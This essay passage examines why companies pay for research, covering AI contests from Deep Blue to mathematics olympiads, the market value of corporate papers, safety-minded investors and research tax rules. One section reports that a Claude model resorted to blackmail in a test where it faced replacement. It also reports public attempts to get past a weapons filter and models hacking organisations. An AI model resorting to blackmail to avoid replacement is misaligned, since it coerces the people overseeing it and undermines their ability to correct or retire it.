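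Suppose a strong company could build a machine that beats the world chess champion for $10 million, while a weak company would need $100 million. If winning would bring in $50 million in profit from new customers, only the strong company will try, and customers can infer from the win that it is strong. If the weak company's cost falls to $30 million, both will do it, and customers can't tell which is stronger. The demonstration also has to depend on the skills the customer is paying for. A hospital that wants software to read medical records learns little from a win at chess.

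### Publishing as certification

A company can also have outsiders check its work. Doctors who treat a few patients can't tell whether a new drug is better than an old one, so drug companies run clinical trials and publish them in medical journals, whose reviewers examine the methods. Azoulay (2002), in *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?*, found that clinical evidence and marketing both raised sales of ulcer drugs, and that marketing raised them more. Clinical results also led companies to do more marketing, which accounted for some of their effect on sales. He concluded that companies have strong private incentives to do clinical research. But a clinical trial tests a particular product, so these incentives are a weaker reason to pay for basic research.

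Papers on basic research mostly reach other scientists. Hicks (1995) argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character* that companies publish partly to show other research organisations that they have tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Organisations barter this knowledge, and a company needs a technical reputation to take part. Public contests are instead aimed at people who don't read the papers.

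### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. IBM spent about $5 million staging the match, according to Shenoy's *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*. That figure excludes the research, which IBM had been doing since 1989. Five people costing $200,000 a year each for eight years would have added $8 million.

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that IBM estimated the match brought it $500 million of free publicity. IBM had claimed over $250 million for the previous year's match, which Deep Blue lost. Companies usually make such estimates by asking what the same coverage would have cost as advertising. But IBM would be very unlikely to spend $500 million on advertisements about chess, and the estimate doesn't show whether the publicity increased computer sales. Still, if the publicity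 was worth even a twentieth of IBM's estimate, or $25 million, it more than covered the cost of the match and the team.

IBM's shares also rose by more than $10 to a record high. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* credits the publicity with adding billions to the company's value, and says that sales of supercomputers boomed. The rise in the share price is weak evidence of the publicity's effect, because IBM had announced a share buyback and a two-for-one share split in late April, and American share prices were rising generally.

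Customers could learn something about IBM's commercial computers from Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue was one of those computers fitted with 512 special chess chips. IBM's team promoted the machine's business uses, including processing data for Lloyd's of London and sifting through compounds for drug companies, but the chess chips were no use for that work. IBM both sponsored the match and competed in it, and Kasparov complained that the company had not given him the full printouts of the computer's calculations.

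Kasparov asked for a rematch and never got one. Another win would have added little to IBM's reputation, and a defeat would have damaged it. The company moved the team to other work and retired the machine, which never competed again, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. IBM's *Deep Blue* credits the project with helping later work on supercomputers, financial modelling and drug development. Some of the knowledge may have remained useful, but IBM had little reason to continue the chess research.

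### Watson

IBM then looked for another contest between a human and a machine. In 2006 one of its computer scientists, David Ferrucci, proposed the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in February 2011 his system, Watson, beat the show's two most successful champions. According to the Computer History Museum, more than 34 million Americans watched.

IBM would not say what Watson cost, and estimates differ enormously. CNN Money (2010) reported a consultant's estimate of $900 million to $1.8 billion over three years, which assumed Watson took 5 to 10 per cent of IBM's research and development budget. KVNF (2014), an American radio station, put it at tens of millions. The lower figure is more plausible. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* describes a team of more than two dozen people who worked for five years. Twenty-five people at $300,000 a year would have cost $37.5 million over that time,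 whereas the consultant's lowest estimate implies $12 million per person per year.

From the beginning, IBM meant to sell Watson's abilities. Ferrucci wanted to build it into products that would help customers use documents and other unstructured information. After the win, IBM presented Watson as the start of a technological revolution (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). It announced a $1 billion investment in a Watson division in 2014 and set up Watson Health in 2015.

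Winning a quiz turned out to be poor evidence that Watson could help treat cancer. Quiz questions have agreed answers, which Watson could look for in encyclopaedias and other texts, but cancer patients' records are often incomplete, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that people had to teach Watson for Oncology how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and that its recommendations were not based on its own insights from patient data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center dropped its own Watson project after spending $62 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*.

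The quiz's fame made this harder for customers to see. Doug Meil, a software architect writing in Communications of the ACM, argued that IBM's vague marketing led technical people not to take Watson seriously and business people to take it too seriously. He also blamed ordinary bad management. IBM had bought several healthcare software companies, pressed them to switch to its own technology and neglected the products their customers already used. Customers began to leave in 2017, and IBM laid off many employees in May 2018.

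In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Neither company disclosed the price, but *IBM sells Watson Health to investment firm Francisco Partners* (Fischer, 2022) cites earlier reports that IBM wanted $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for Watson Health, so a $1 billion sale would have recovered about a quarter of that, plus whatever the businesses had earned in the meantime.

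Watson did better as a brand. By 2021 IBM was using the name for software that automates routine work such as customer service. Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021) quotes IBM's claim that Watson had 40,000 customers. We can't tell how many of them came because of the quiz show.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Google offered a $1 million prize but did not publish the cost of the research. The advertising festival Cannes Lions (2016) lists the match as a campaign, with 280 million viewers and 35,000 news articles. These figures come from the campaign's own entry and measure attention rather than sales. Google also reported a surge in sales of Go boards in South Korea, but it earned nothing from them.

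MediaPost's *AlphaGo Might Be The Most Effective Marketing Campaign Ever* (2016) may have been right about the attention AlphaGo drew, but DeepMind had almost nothing to sell to the public at the time. Google may have benefited later. In Korea in April 2026, it marked the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and its local president also called the country the Asia-Pacific region's fastest-growing market for Gemini use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

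DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017 but continued the research. Later that year it introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. Publicity explains this later work less well than it explains the match, because far fewer people paid attention to AlphaZero. DeepMind wanted general methods of learning, and games were a convenient way to test them.

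DeepMind's AlphaFold demonstration was itself a useful scientific result. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that have not yet been published. In 2020 AlphaFold's predictions were far better than its rivals', and many were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and a European research institute later put more than 200 million predicted shapes online for anyone to use.

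CASP was a more informative contest than the chess match because its organisers were independent and the task was close to what users needed. Biologists could also check AlphaFold's predictions against proteins in their own laboratories. The work helped Google's parent company start a drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs, which in January 2024 announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront. Some of that money paid for the skill AlphaFold had demonstrated. Even so, DeepMind has since reportedly disbanded the AlphaFold team.

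### Mathematics contests

AI labs now compete in mathematics, where outsiders can check an answer even if they don't know how a model found it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, each scoring 35 points out of 42. The competition's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. The tie made the result less useful as a signal to customers, because it gave them no reason to prefer either lab.

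Research mathematics is harder to turn into a contest. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about. The executive deleted his claim. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had kept secret. OpenAI first said its model had probably answered six correctly, but withdrew one after experts examined it.

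Some labs have also announced new mathematical proofs. These keep their scientific value after the publicity fades, and a computer can sometimes check every step. Few businesses buy proofs, though, so the labs have to hope that customers see them as evidence of skill at programming or other work.

A company that wants publicity will choose problems with a clear end point, preferably contests with a winner that newspapers can report. Much basic research has neither. Once the contest is over, the company needs another reason to pay the researchers. DeepMind found one after AlphaGo, but IBM did not after Deep Blue.

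### Whether AI safety has anything like a chess match

Alignment research has no obvious equivalent of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, where one win was enough. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may misbehave in the next one. If it passes all 1,000, and the tests resemble ordinary use, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. A model that does a million tasks a day could still fail nearly 3,000 of them. The tests provide even less assurance if the model can recognise them and behave differently.

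In February 2025, Anthropic ran something close to a safety contest, inviting the public to get past a filter meant to stop its model from helping people make chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. The company learned about the filter's weaknesses, but newspapers could report that the attackers had won. Even a perfect result would not have shown that the model itself was well aligned, because the filter was a defence against misuse.

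Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, can produce more appealing demonstrations. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They strengthened the pattern and, for a day, let the public talk to the resulting version, which kept bringing up the bridge. Anyone could see that the researchers had changed something specific inside the model. But a bank would learn little from this about whether the model would report honestly on the bank's accounts. A lab that funds interpretability for publicity will prefer amusing examples to years of work on whether the method is reliable.

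Labs also publish tests that make their models look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario where an engineer was about to replace it. Publishing this may have helped Anthropic's reputation, because a careless lab would probably not have looked for the problem. But customers can misread such reports. If one lab finds 20 failures in 1,000 tests and another finds one in 50, both models failed 2 per cent of the time, but the first lab has 20 embarrassing examples and the second has one. If customers judged labs by the number of examples, labs would have a reason to test less.

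### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think labs exaggerate their models' dangers to make the models sound powerful. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The charge returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Altman may have been right about the publicity, even though he ran Anthropic's main competitor.

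Anthropic answered that defenders needed time to fix their software before others had such a model. It also published hundreds of pages about Mythos. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on these documents, describes how the model built web pages that could take control of the most protected part of a visitor's fully updated computer. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher outside Anthropic, said that the model's abilities required urgent international cooperation, according to Fortune's *Anthropic* page. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI hacking was a real danger.

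A warning can be true and still attract customers. It is more believable if the lab gives up sales, as Anthropic did by not offering Mythos to everyone. A lab gives up less if it is short of computing power or can charge the selected customers a high price. A warning about hacking mainly advertises what a model can do, so it gives the lab a reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, but much less reason to pay for research on making the model do what its developers intend.

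### Whether business customers pay for safety

Anthropic's success with businesses doesn't show whether they prefer a supplier known for safety, because programmers also like its model, Claude. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical managers in mid-2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 32 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, compared with 25 per cent for OpenAI. Menlo attributed much of Anthropic's gain to Claude's skill at programming.

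Surveying buyers helps only a little, because managers can say that safety matters without committing to anything, and they may mean different things by "safety". Business contracts for AI typically cover data protection, reliable service and who pays if someone sues over copyright. A supplier can meet most of these terms without an alignment team.

Consumers sometimes respond to a company's principles. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within days Claude was the top free app in Apple's US App Store. But downloading a free app is a small commitment, and the dispute was not about alignment research.

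The evidence is too crude to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If a lab has $10 billion in annual sales and keeps half of any additional sales after costs, a $30 million alignment team would pay for itself if its reputation raised sales by 0.6 per cent. A survey of 150 managers could not detect a difference that small.

A better test would be whether customers leave a lab after its models cause harm. The incidents of 2026 are an imperfect test because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. A business that switched from one to the other in response would still have had a supplier whose models had done this.

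## What investors pay for a company's science

Investors have a reason to look for anything that could affect a company's profits, including research that its customers may never notice. If they expect the company's science to make money, they should pay more for its shares. Economists therefore use share prices to estimate what research is worth to the company that does it. In principle the estimate includes every benefit described so far, from cheaper hiring to friendlier regulators, because all of them should eventually raise profits.

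### Pricing something nobody sells

Investors usually value a technology company at more than its buildings, machines and inventories are worth. To find out how much of the difference comes from science, economists compare many companies over many years using a formula like this:

ln V = a + b₁ ln A + b₂ ln R + b₃ ln P + b₄ ln S

- V is the company's market value.
- A is its physical assets.
- R is its accumulated spending on research and development.
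- P is its stock of patents.
- S is its publication stock.
- a and the four b's are numbers that economists estimate from the data.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which lets the formula work in percentages.

If b₄ is 0.08, a company with a 1 per cent larger publication stock is worth 0.08 per cent more, with everything else in the formula equal. Economists call b₄ the elasticity of market value to publication stock. Suppose a $2 billion company has a publication stock of 150. One per cent of that stock is 1.5 papers, and 0.08 per cent of $2 billion is $1.6 million, so one more paper is associated with about $1.1 million of extra value. Economists interpret this as a shadow price, which is what something is worth to its owner when nobody trades it.

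This reading holds only if investors forecast profits correctly on average, the company tries to maximise its expected profits, and it cannot change its scientific capability quickly and cheaply. If investors are too impatient to care about research that pays off in fifteen years, the shadow price will be too low. If any rival could quickly build the same laboratory, it would be worth no more than it cost to build.

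The hardest condition to meet is that the formula includes everything that raises both a company's value and its output of papers. Economists can remove the effect of anything permanent, such as a famous brand, by comparing each company only with itself in other years. But a new chief executive might hire more scientists and also run the factories better, and economists using the formula would then attribute some of the factories' profit to the papers.

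### The falling price of a paper

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) applied this method to data from 1980 to 2006 on 4,608 listed American companies. Employees of these companies had helped write 452,297 scientific papers. A new paper with an average number of citations added one to a company's publication stock, then counted for 0.85 the following year and about 0.2 after ten years.

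Over the whole period, the elasticity was 0.08, or about $1.1 million a paper. The dollar figure is rough because it comes from dividing the average market value of all the companies by the average publication stock of only those that published. Publishing companies were larger, so the true value per paper is probably higher.

Companies published less and less during these years. Part of the decline came from newly listed companies that published little, but existing companies also cut back. The typical publishing company produced about 20 per cent fewer papers per decade, and companies that had already published in the early 1980s produced about 25 per cent fewer. Nearly all of the fall was in the most influential journals.

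The papers also lost value, both to investors and to companies that bought other companies:

| What Arora and colleagues measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one paper to a company with an established research programme | about $900,000 (1980s) | about $295,000 (following decade) |
| Elasticity of market value to papers in high-impact journals | 0.24 (1980) | about 0 (2006) |
| Elasticity of acquisition price to the target's papers | 0.17 (1985–1997) | −0.04, indistinguishable from 0 (1998–2007) |
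| Elasticity of acquisition price to the target's patents | 0.07 (1985–1997) | 0.07 (1998–2007) |

The figures in the first row come from a straight line fitted to the whole period. That line would give a paper a negative value if extended to 2006, so it is more reliable as evidence that the price fell than as an estimate of the price in any particular year.

The acquisition prices come from 26,884 deals, though only 836 of the companies bought had published anything. They are a useful check on the stock-market estimates because managers examine a company before setting a price for it, while most shareholders know much less about its laboratory. They are also better evidence that patents kept their value, because the stock-market elasticity for patents showed no downward trend but was close to zero throughout.

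IBM shows the change on a large scale. Its scientists published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Meanwhile its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 853 in 1992 and 3,626 in 2006.

The drug industry was an exception. Drug companies published more papers overall, though fewer in high-impact journals, and the value of their papers did not clearly fall. This fits with *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* (Simeth and Cincera, 2016), which found that the effect of American companies' papers on their market value differed between industries. On average, the papers raised market value even after allowing for research spending and the number and quality of patents, but this effect could still have been shrinking over time.

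### Lower benefits or higher costs

Companies might do less science because it costs more or because it benefits them less. To separate these explanations, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi looked at the value of the science companies already had. Higher costs should make existing science more valuable, just as higher building costs raise the price of existing houses, while lower benefits should make it less valuable. Its value fell, so they tentatively concluded that lower benefits mattered more than higher costs.

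Science did not become less useful for inventing things. Companies that published research cited scientific papers more often in their patents over time, and the papers they cited were about ten years old throughout. But a company can use science without producing it. In a survey the economists cite, 49 per cent of innovating American companies said their most important new product between 2007 and 2009 had come from outside the company. Buying inventions may have reduced the benefit of doing research, as it did for the Absorbers.

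The decline may have other causes. An earlier draft, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), linked it to globalisation and to companies selling a narrower range of products. The link to narrower product ranges would follow from Nelson's argument that a diversified company has more uses for an unexpected finding. The published version discusses both causes but does not test them.

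### Whether companies only published less

Perhaps companies did as much science as before but kept more of it secret. IBM gave its scientists a reason to keep work secret when, from 1989, it required them to earn between 25 and 50 per cent of the points in its reward system through patents.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi doubt that secrecy explains most of the decline. A secretive company would probably hold back its most commercially useful findings first, but the papers that disappeared were mostly in high-impact journals, which publish more basic research. If scientific skill had remained valuable, companies would also have kept paying extra for it when they bought other companies, even if they planned to stop publishing afterwards. Government surveys, which don't rely on papers, also show that research made up a shrinking share of companies' research and development spending.

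Secrecy could still have exaggerated the fall in price. If a company used to publish most of its science and now publishes a third of it, its papers are a worse guide to how good its scientists are. The statistical link between papers and market value would then weaken even if investors valued the scientists as highly as ever. The acquisition prices don't fully avoid this problem, because the companies bought may have become more secretive too. The government surveys do avoid it, but they measure what companies spent on research, not what the research was worth.

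### Use by the company and use by rivals

Science may have become less valuable to companies because more of the benefit went to competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) found that a company's market value was higher when its own patents cited its papers and lower when rivals' patents did. Their paper, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, is a later version of their study of corporate papers and the patents that cite them. It gives more weight to citations from rivals whose products overlap more with the company's.

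Promising fields attract rivals too, so rivals may cite a company's papers most when its prospects are best, which would hide some of the harm they do. To correct for this, the economists used differences in state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some rivals than for others. They estimated that 0.63 citations from a company's own patents made up for one from a rival's. They had no similar correction for the company's own citations, so the benefit of those may be overstated and the real number could be higher. The effects of both kinds of citation were only just statistically significant.

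The science that was most useful to a company was also most useful to other companies, so a company can't easily avoid the problem by publishing only what rivals don't want. When a company's own patents cited one of its papers, other companies' patents cited that paper 1.1 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for its other papers.

Between 1980 and 2015, companies became about 150 per cent more likely to cite their own science in patents, but their rivals became about 350 per cent more likely to cite it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer calculate that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publishing. Their calculation assumes that citations affect how much companies publish, which they don't claim to have proved. The decline in research as a share of corporate research and development seems to have stopped in 2008, at about 20 per cent, earlier than the decline in papers.

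This history doesn't fit well with the view that companies do science because they are rich. The economists point to other research showing that markets became more concentrated, with a few very successful companies pulling ahead. If excess profits had been paying for science, those companies should have done more of it. The number of papers IBM published peaked in 1992, when it was losing billions of dollars, so a lack of money could explain why the number began to fall. But it was still falling in the late 1990s, when IBM was making large profits again.

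### Publishing to get investors' attention

Investors can only pay for research they know about. *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2023) studies companies that were followed by fewer analysts after brokerage firms merged or closed. Those companies quickly began to publish more scientific papers. The effect was strongest among companies that had trouble raising money, attracted little investor demand, or had less to lose if rivals read their work. Baruffaldi and colleagues found no change in the companies' patenting.

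The speed of the increase suggests that the companies were mostly writing up work they had already done, since a new research programme would take years to produce results. A company's need to impress investors may therefore explain why it publishes research but not why it does the research.

Investors do seem to notice some papers. In *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions*, Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025) studied 2,082 drug patents whose inventions had also appeared in a scientific paper. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Investors responded more strongly to the paper when the invention was more original, as measured by the number of new technical terms in the patent. When a patent had twice as many new terms, the response was about 7 per cent larger. Originality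 no longer made a clear difference when the patent office later published the application or granted the patent, perhaps because investors had already taken it into account.

All these inventions later received patents, and a patent on a drug can be worth billions of dollars. The study is therefore a poor guide to what investors would pay for a finding that the company lets everyone use.

### Papers on artificial intelligence

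AI companies were publishing more while others published less. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) found in *Publishing to Coordinate* that the number of AI papers from listed American companies rose from 2,592 in 2014 to 6,609 in 2019. They suggest that some companies publish to persuade their suppliers to adopt AI. A parts maker might hesitate to buy an AI system for checking quality if its main customer could lose interest in AI. By publishing research, the customer shows all its suppliers at once that it is serious about AI and gives them technical details they can use.

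In their data, a large rise in a company's AI papers (one standard deviation) went with 7.1 per cent more AI staff at its suppliers the following year. That is only about one extra person, given the average number of AI staff used for the estimate. Companies tended to have higher sales after their suppliers hired more AI staff. AI patents were not linked to suppliers' hiring, and AI papers were not linked to hiring by customers, business partners or competitors.

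Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural experiment to rule out other explanations, and they measured the benefit in sales rather than market value. The mechanism also works less well for an AI lab. A lab's main suppliers sell chips and computing power and don't need alignment papers to convince them to invest in AI. The businesses that might adopt AI because of a lab's papers are its customers, and the study found no effect on customers.

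### What investors might pay for alignment research

None of these estimates gives a price for an alignment paper, because the publication stocks combine all kinds of science and most of the data come from before labs had large alignment teams. The results on rivals' use suggest that an alignment method would raise a lab's value if the lab used it in its own products. Rivals who copied the method would hurt the lab only if it had been winning customers by being more reliable than they were.

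What investors pay for alignment research would be hard to measure even with better data. The formula needs many companies with different amounts of alignment research, and only a few labs do much of it. An event study needs shares that trade every day and effects large enough to stand out from ordinary price movements. Suppose a listed lab is worth $1 trillion and its share price typically moves by 2 per cent a day for unrelated reasons. If each alignment paper added $100 million, or 0.01 per cent, it would take about 160,000 papers to detect the effect reliably, compared with sixteen if each added $10 billion.

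A thirty-person team costing $30 million a year needs to add only 0.003 per cent a year to the value of such a lab to pay for itself. Even if investors valued the team at many times its cost, the effect on the share price could be too small to see. A manager deciding whether to keep the team will therefore learn little from the stock market.

Large failures are easier to see. In February 2023 Google ran an ad in which its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. A year later Alphabet lost about $90 billion in a day after its Gemini model drew historically inaccurate pictures of people. The second case is closer to alignment, because Google had trained the model to show a diverse range of people and the model did so where Google had not intended.

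These losses are much larger than the cost of any alignment team, but they may be weak evidence of what investors think of safety. Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its own search engine the day before Alphabet's shares fell in 2023, so investors may have been more worried about competition than about one wrong answer. By mid-May the shares were worth more than before the mistake. If only a tenth of a $90 billion loss were permanent, a $30 million team would still pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a failure by a third of a percentage point.

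OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their models broke into other organisations in 2026. Their large shareholders were publicly traded, but those companies have many other businesses. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a lab worth $800 billion, a 5 per cent fall in the lab's value costs the company $10 billion, or a third of 1 per cent of its own value, which is less than its shares move on an ordinary day.

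### Investors who want safety for its own sake

Some investors have backed labs partly because they care about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Investors like him might accept a lower return from a lab that spends more on alignment.

Investors who care about safety have less influence as a lab needs more money. Suppose they have $1 billion and would pay 10 per cent more than others for shares in a careful lab. A lab that needs $1 billion can sell them all its new shares, for about $90 million more than ordinary investors would pay. A lab that needs $30 billion has to raise most of it from ordinary investors, at a price they will accept. In 2023 Amazon alone agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than thirty times what Tallinn's round had raised.

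In September 2024 investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. The company had no product and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Sutskever was one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and investors may have been paying for a share in whatever he built next rather than for safety research in particular. One investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed an AI safety bill in California that summer.

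A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to investors, and American law lets investors sue if the filing leaves out something important. Companies therefore have a reason to mention a danger even if they expect it to have no effect on the share price. So Anthropic's disclosure of the training delay mentioned earlier doesn't show how much investors care about such delays.

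A lab can also pay for alignment research that its investors don't value. Anthropic and, since its reorganisation, OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But investors will pay less for a lab's shares if they expect it to spend money on work that earns them nothing. A lab that covers its own costs can tolerate a lower share price, but one that is losing money has to sell new shares at that price, so it has more reason to cut research its investors don't want.

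## Tax credits and deductions for research

A government can make research cheaper for a company by taxing the company less. Projects that were not quite worth their cost may then become profitable, including some that investors would otherwise want the company to drop.

A deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a credit directly reduces its tax bill, as Muresianu and Watson explain in *Reviewing the Federal Tax Treatment of Research & Development Expenses*. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a $100 deduction saves a company $21 and a $100 credit saves it $100. The timing of these savings also matters, because a company can earn a return on tax it has not yet paid.

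### The same salaries under different rules

Suppose a company spends $100 million on salaries for researchers in the United States. If it can deduct the whole amount immediately, it saves $21 million in tax in the first year. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, starting in the middle of the first, it deducts only $10 million that year and saves $2.1 million. It then deducts $20 million in each of the next four years and the last $10 million in the sixth. The total saving is still $21 million, but most of it comes later.

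A company with no taxable profit saves no tax at first under either rule. Its research costs add to a loss, which American law lets it carry forward and deduct from later profits. These losses can offset at most 80 per cent of the profit in any one year, so a company needs a profit of $125 million to use a $100 million loss all at once.

| Company's position | Saved in year 1 | Saved later | Value today, at 10% a year |
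|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable profit, immediate deduction | $21 million | $0 | $21 million |
| Taxable profit, five-year spreading | $2.1 million | $18.9 million | $16.7 million |
| No taxable profit until year 6, immediate deduction | $0 | $21 million | $13 million |

Spreading the deduction over several years can also leave a company that lost money with a taxable profit. A company with $100 million in sales and $110 million in research salaries loses $10 million. If it can deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $89 million and owes nearly $19 million in tax.

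### The American rules

For decades, American companies could deduct research costs immediately. A 2017 law made them spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign ones over fifteen, for tax years beginning after 2021, according to IRS guidance (*Rev. Proc. 2025-28*, 2025). A law signed on 4 July 2025 restored immediate deduction of domestic costs for tax years beginning after 2024 but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign research. Both laws count software development as research.

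Immediate deduction mainly stops the tax from discouraging research. If research costs $100 million and brings in $110 million, the company gains 10 per cent before tax. With a 21 per cent tax and an immediate deduction, the research costs $79 million and brings in $86.9 million after tax, which is still a gain of 10 per cent. The deduction does not favour research over most other work, because companies can also deduct the salaries of their sales staff immediately.

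Section 41 of the *Internal Revenue Code* subsidizes research through a tax credit worth 20 per cent of a company's qualifying spending above a base amount. The base must be at least half of current qualifying spending, so the credit is usually only 10 per cent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026).

Many companies choose a simpler version of the credit, which pays 14 per cent of research spending above half the company's average over the previous three years. A company that spends $100 million every year gets 14 per cent of $50 million, or $7 million. It must reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, so it gains about $5.5 million. If it spends an extra $10 million in one year, its credit is $1.4 million higher that year but about $0.23 million lower in each of the next three years, because the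 extra spending raises its average. Averaging over both versions, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit is worth 8.2 per cent of additional research spending.

Section 41 has a separate 20 per cent credit for basic research that a company pays a university or certain non-profit organisations to do under a written contract. The research must have no specific commercial objective, and the credit covers only payments above a base amount. Few companies use this credit. They cannot claim it for basic research by their own staff, though that work may count towards the ordinary credit.

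### Credits for companies without profits

The American research credit is not refundable, so the government won't pay out any part of it that exceeds a company's tax bill. A large company can use it to cancel at most roughly three-quarters of its income tax. It can apply the rest to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to twenty years. If a company has to wait five years to use a $7 million credit, the credit is worth about $4.3 million today, discounted at 10 per cent a year. If the company fails before then, the credit is worth nothing. Some start-ups with annual sales of no more than $5 million can use the credit against payroll tax instead.

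Britain pays research tax credits even to companies that make no profit. For accounting periods beginning from April 2024, its main scheme offers a taxable credit of 20 per cent of qualifying research costs. A loss-making company that spends £100 million on qualifying research can receive £16.2 million in cash after tax, subject to a cap linked to its payroll taxes. Cash is much more useful to a company short of money than a credit it may be able to use in five years.

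### How much research the incentives produce

The 2022 change let economists test what happens when research becomes more expensive after tax. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares companies that came under the new rule earlier with those that came under it later. A company whose financial year ended in December 2022 had to spread its deductions that year. A company whose financial year ended in September 2022 had begun that year before the rule took effect, so it could still deduct everything. The economists weighted the companies to make the two groups similar, and checked that the groups' research spending had changed in similar ways before the rule took effect.

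Research spending at the affected companies fell by about 4.5 per cent relative to the others. Among the most research-intensive companies it fell by 11.6 per cent, or $18 billion in the first year. The dollar figure is uncertain, since Cowx and colleagues had put it at $12.2 billion in a July 2024 draft. The study also covers only one year, and some companies had not planned for the change because they expected Congress to repeal it first.

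Companies that had trouble raising money cut their research, while others mostly kept theirs and spent less on share buybacks and equipment. This suggests that much of the fall in research spending came from a shortage of cash. In the example above, spreading the deduction over several years lowers its value by only $4.3 million but raises the first year's tax bill by $18.9 million. A rich company can pay that and wait for the later deductions, but a poorer one may have to cut research that it still expects to be profitable, as Arrow's argument about internal funds implies.

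Studies of the credit usually report an elasticity, the percentage by which research spending rises when its cost falls by 1 per cent. The Congressional Research Service notes that older studies found an elasticity of about 1, while recent ones found between 2 and 4. Rao found 2 for the credit's first ten years. Chang compared American states with different tax incentives and found between 2.8 and 3.8. But a state's credit can attract research that a company would otherwise have done in another state, so state comparisons may exaggerate the national effect.

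Using these elasticities, the Congressional Research Service calculates that the credit raises research spending by 9 to 34 per cent. Some of that increase may go to higher pay rather than more research, because salaries make up about 70 per cent of qualifying spending and the credit may lead companies to compete harder for the same scientists.

Companies can also relabel other spending as research. China once cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and Chen, Liu and two colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of the research these companies reported. The 2022 change in the United States gave companies a reason to describe research as ordinary work instead. If they did this in their published accounts as well as their tax returns, relabelling could explain part of the fall that Cowx and colleagues measured.

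### Why a uniform credit favours applied research

A tax credit that pays the same percentage for all research has the most effect on projects that were already nearly profitable. Suppose a company is considering two projects that cost $10 million each. A basic research project would be worth $6 million to the company and $30 million to society, while an applied project would be worth $9.5 million to the company and $12 million to society. An 8 per cent credit lowers the cost of each to $9.2 million, so the company does the applied project but still rejects the basic one.

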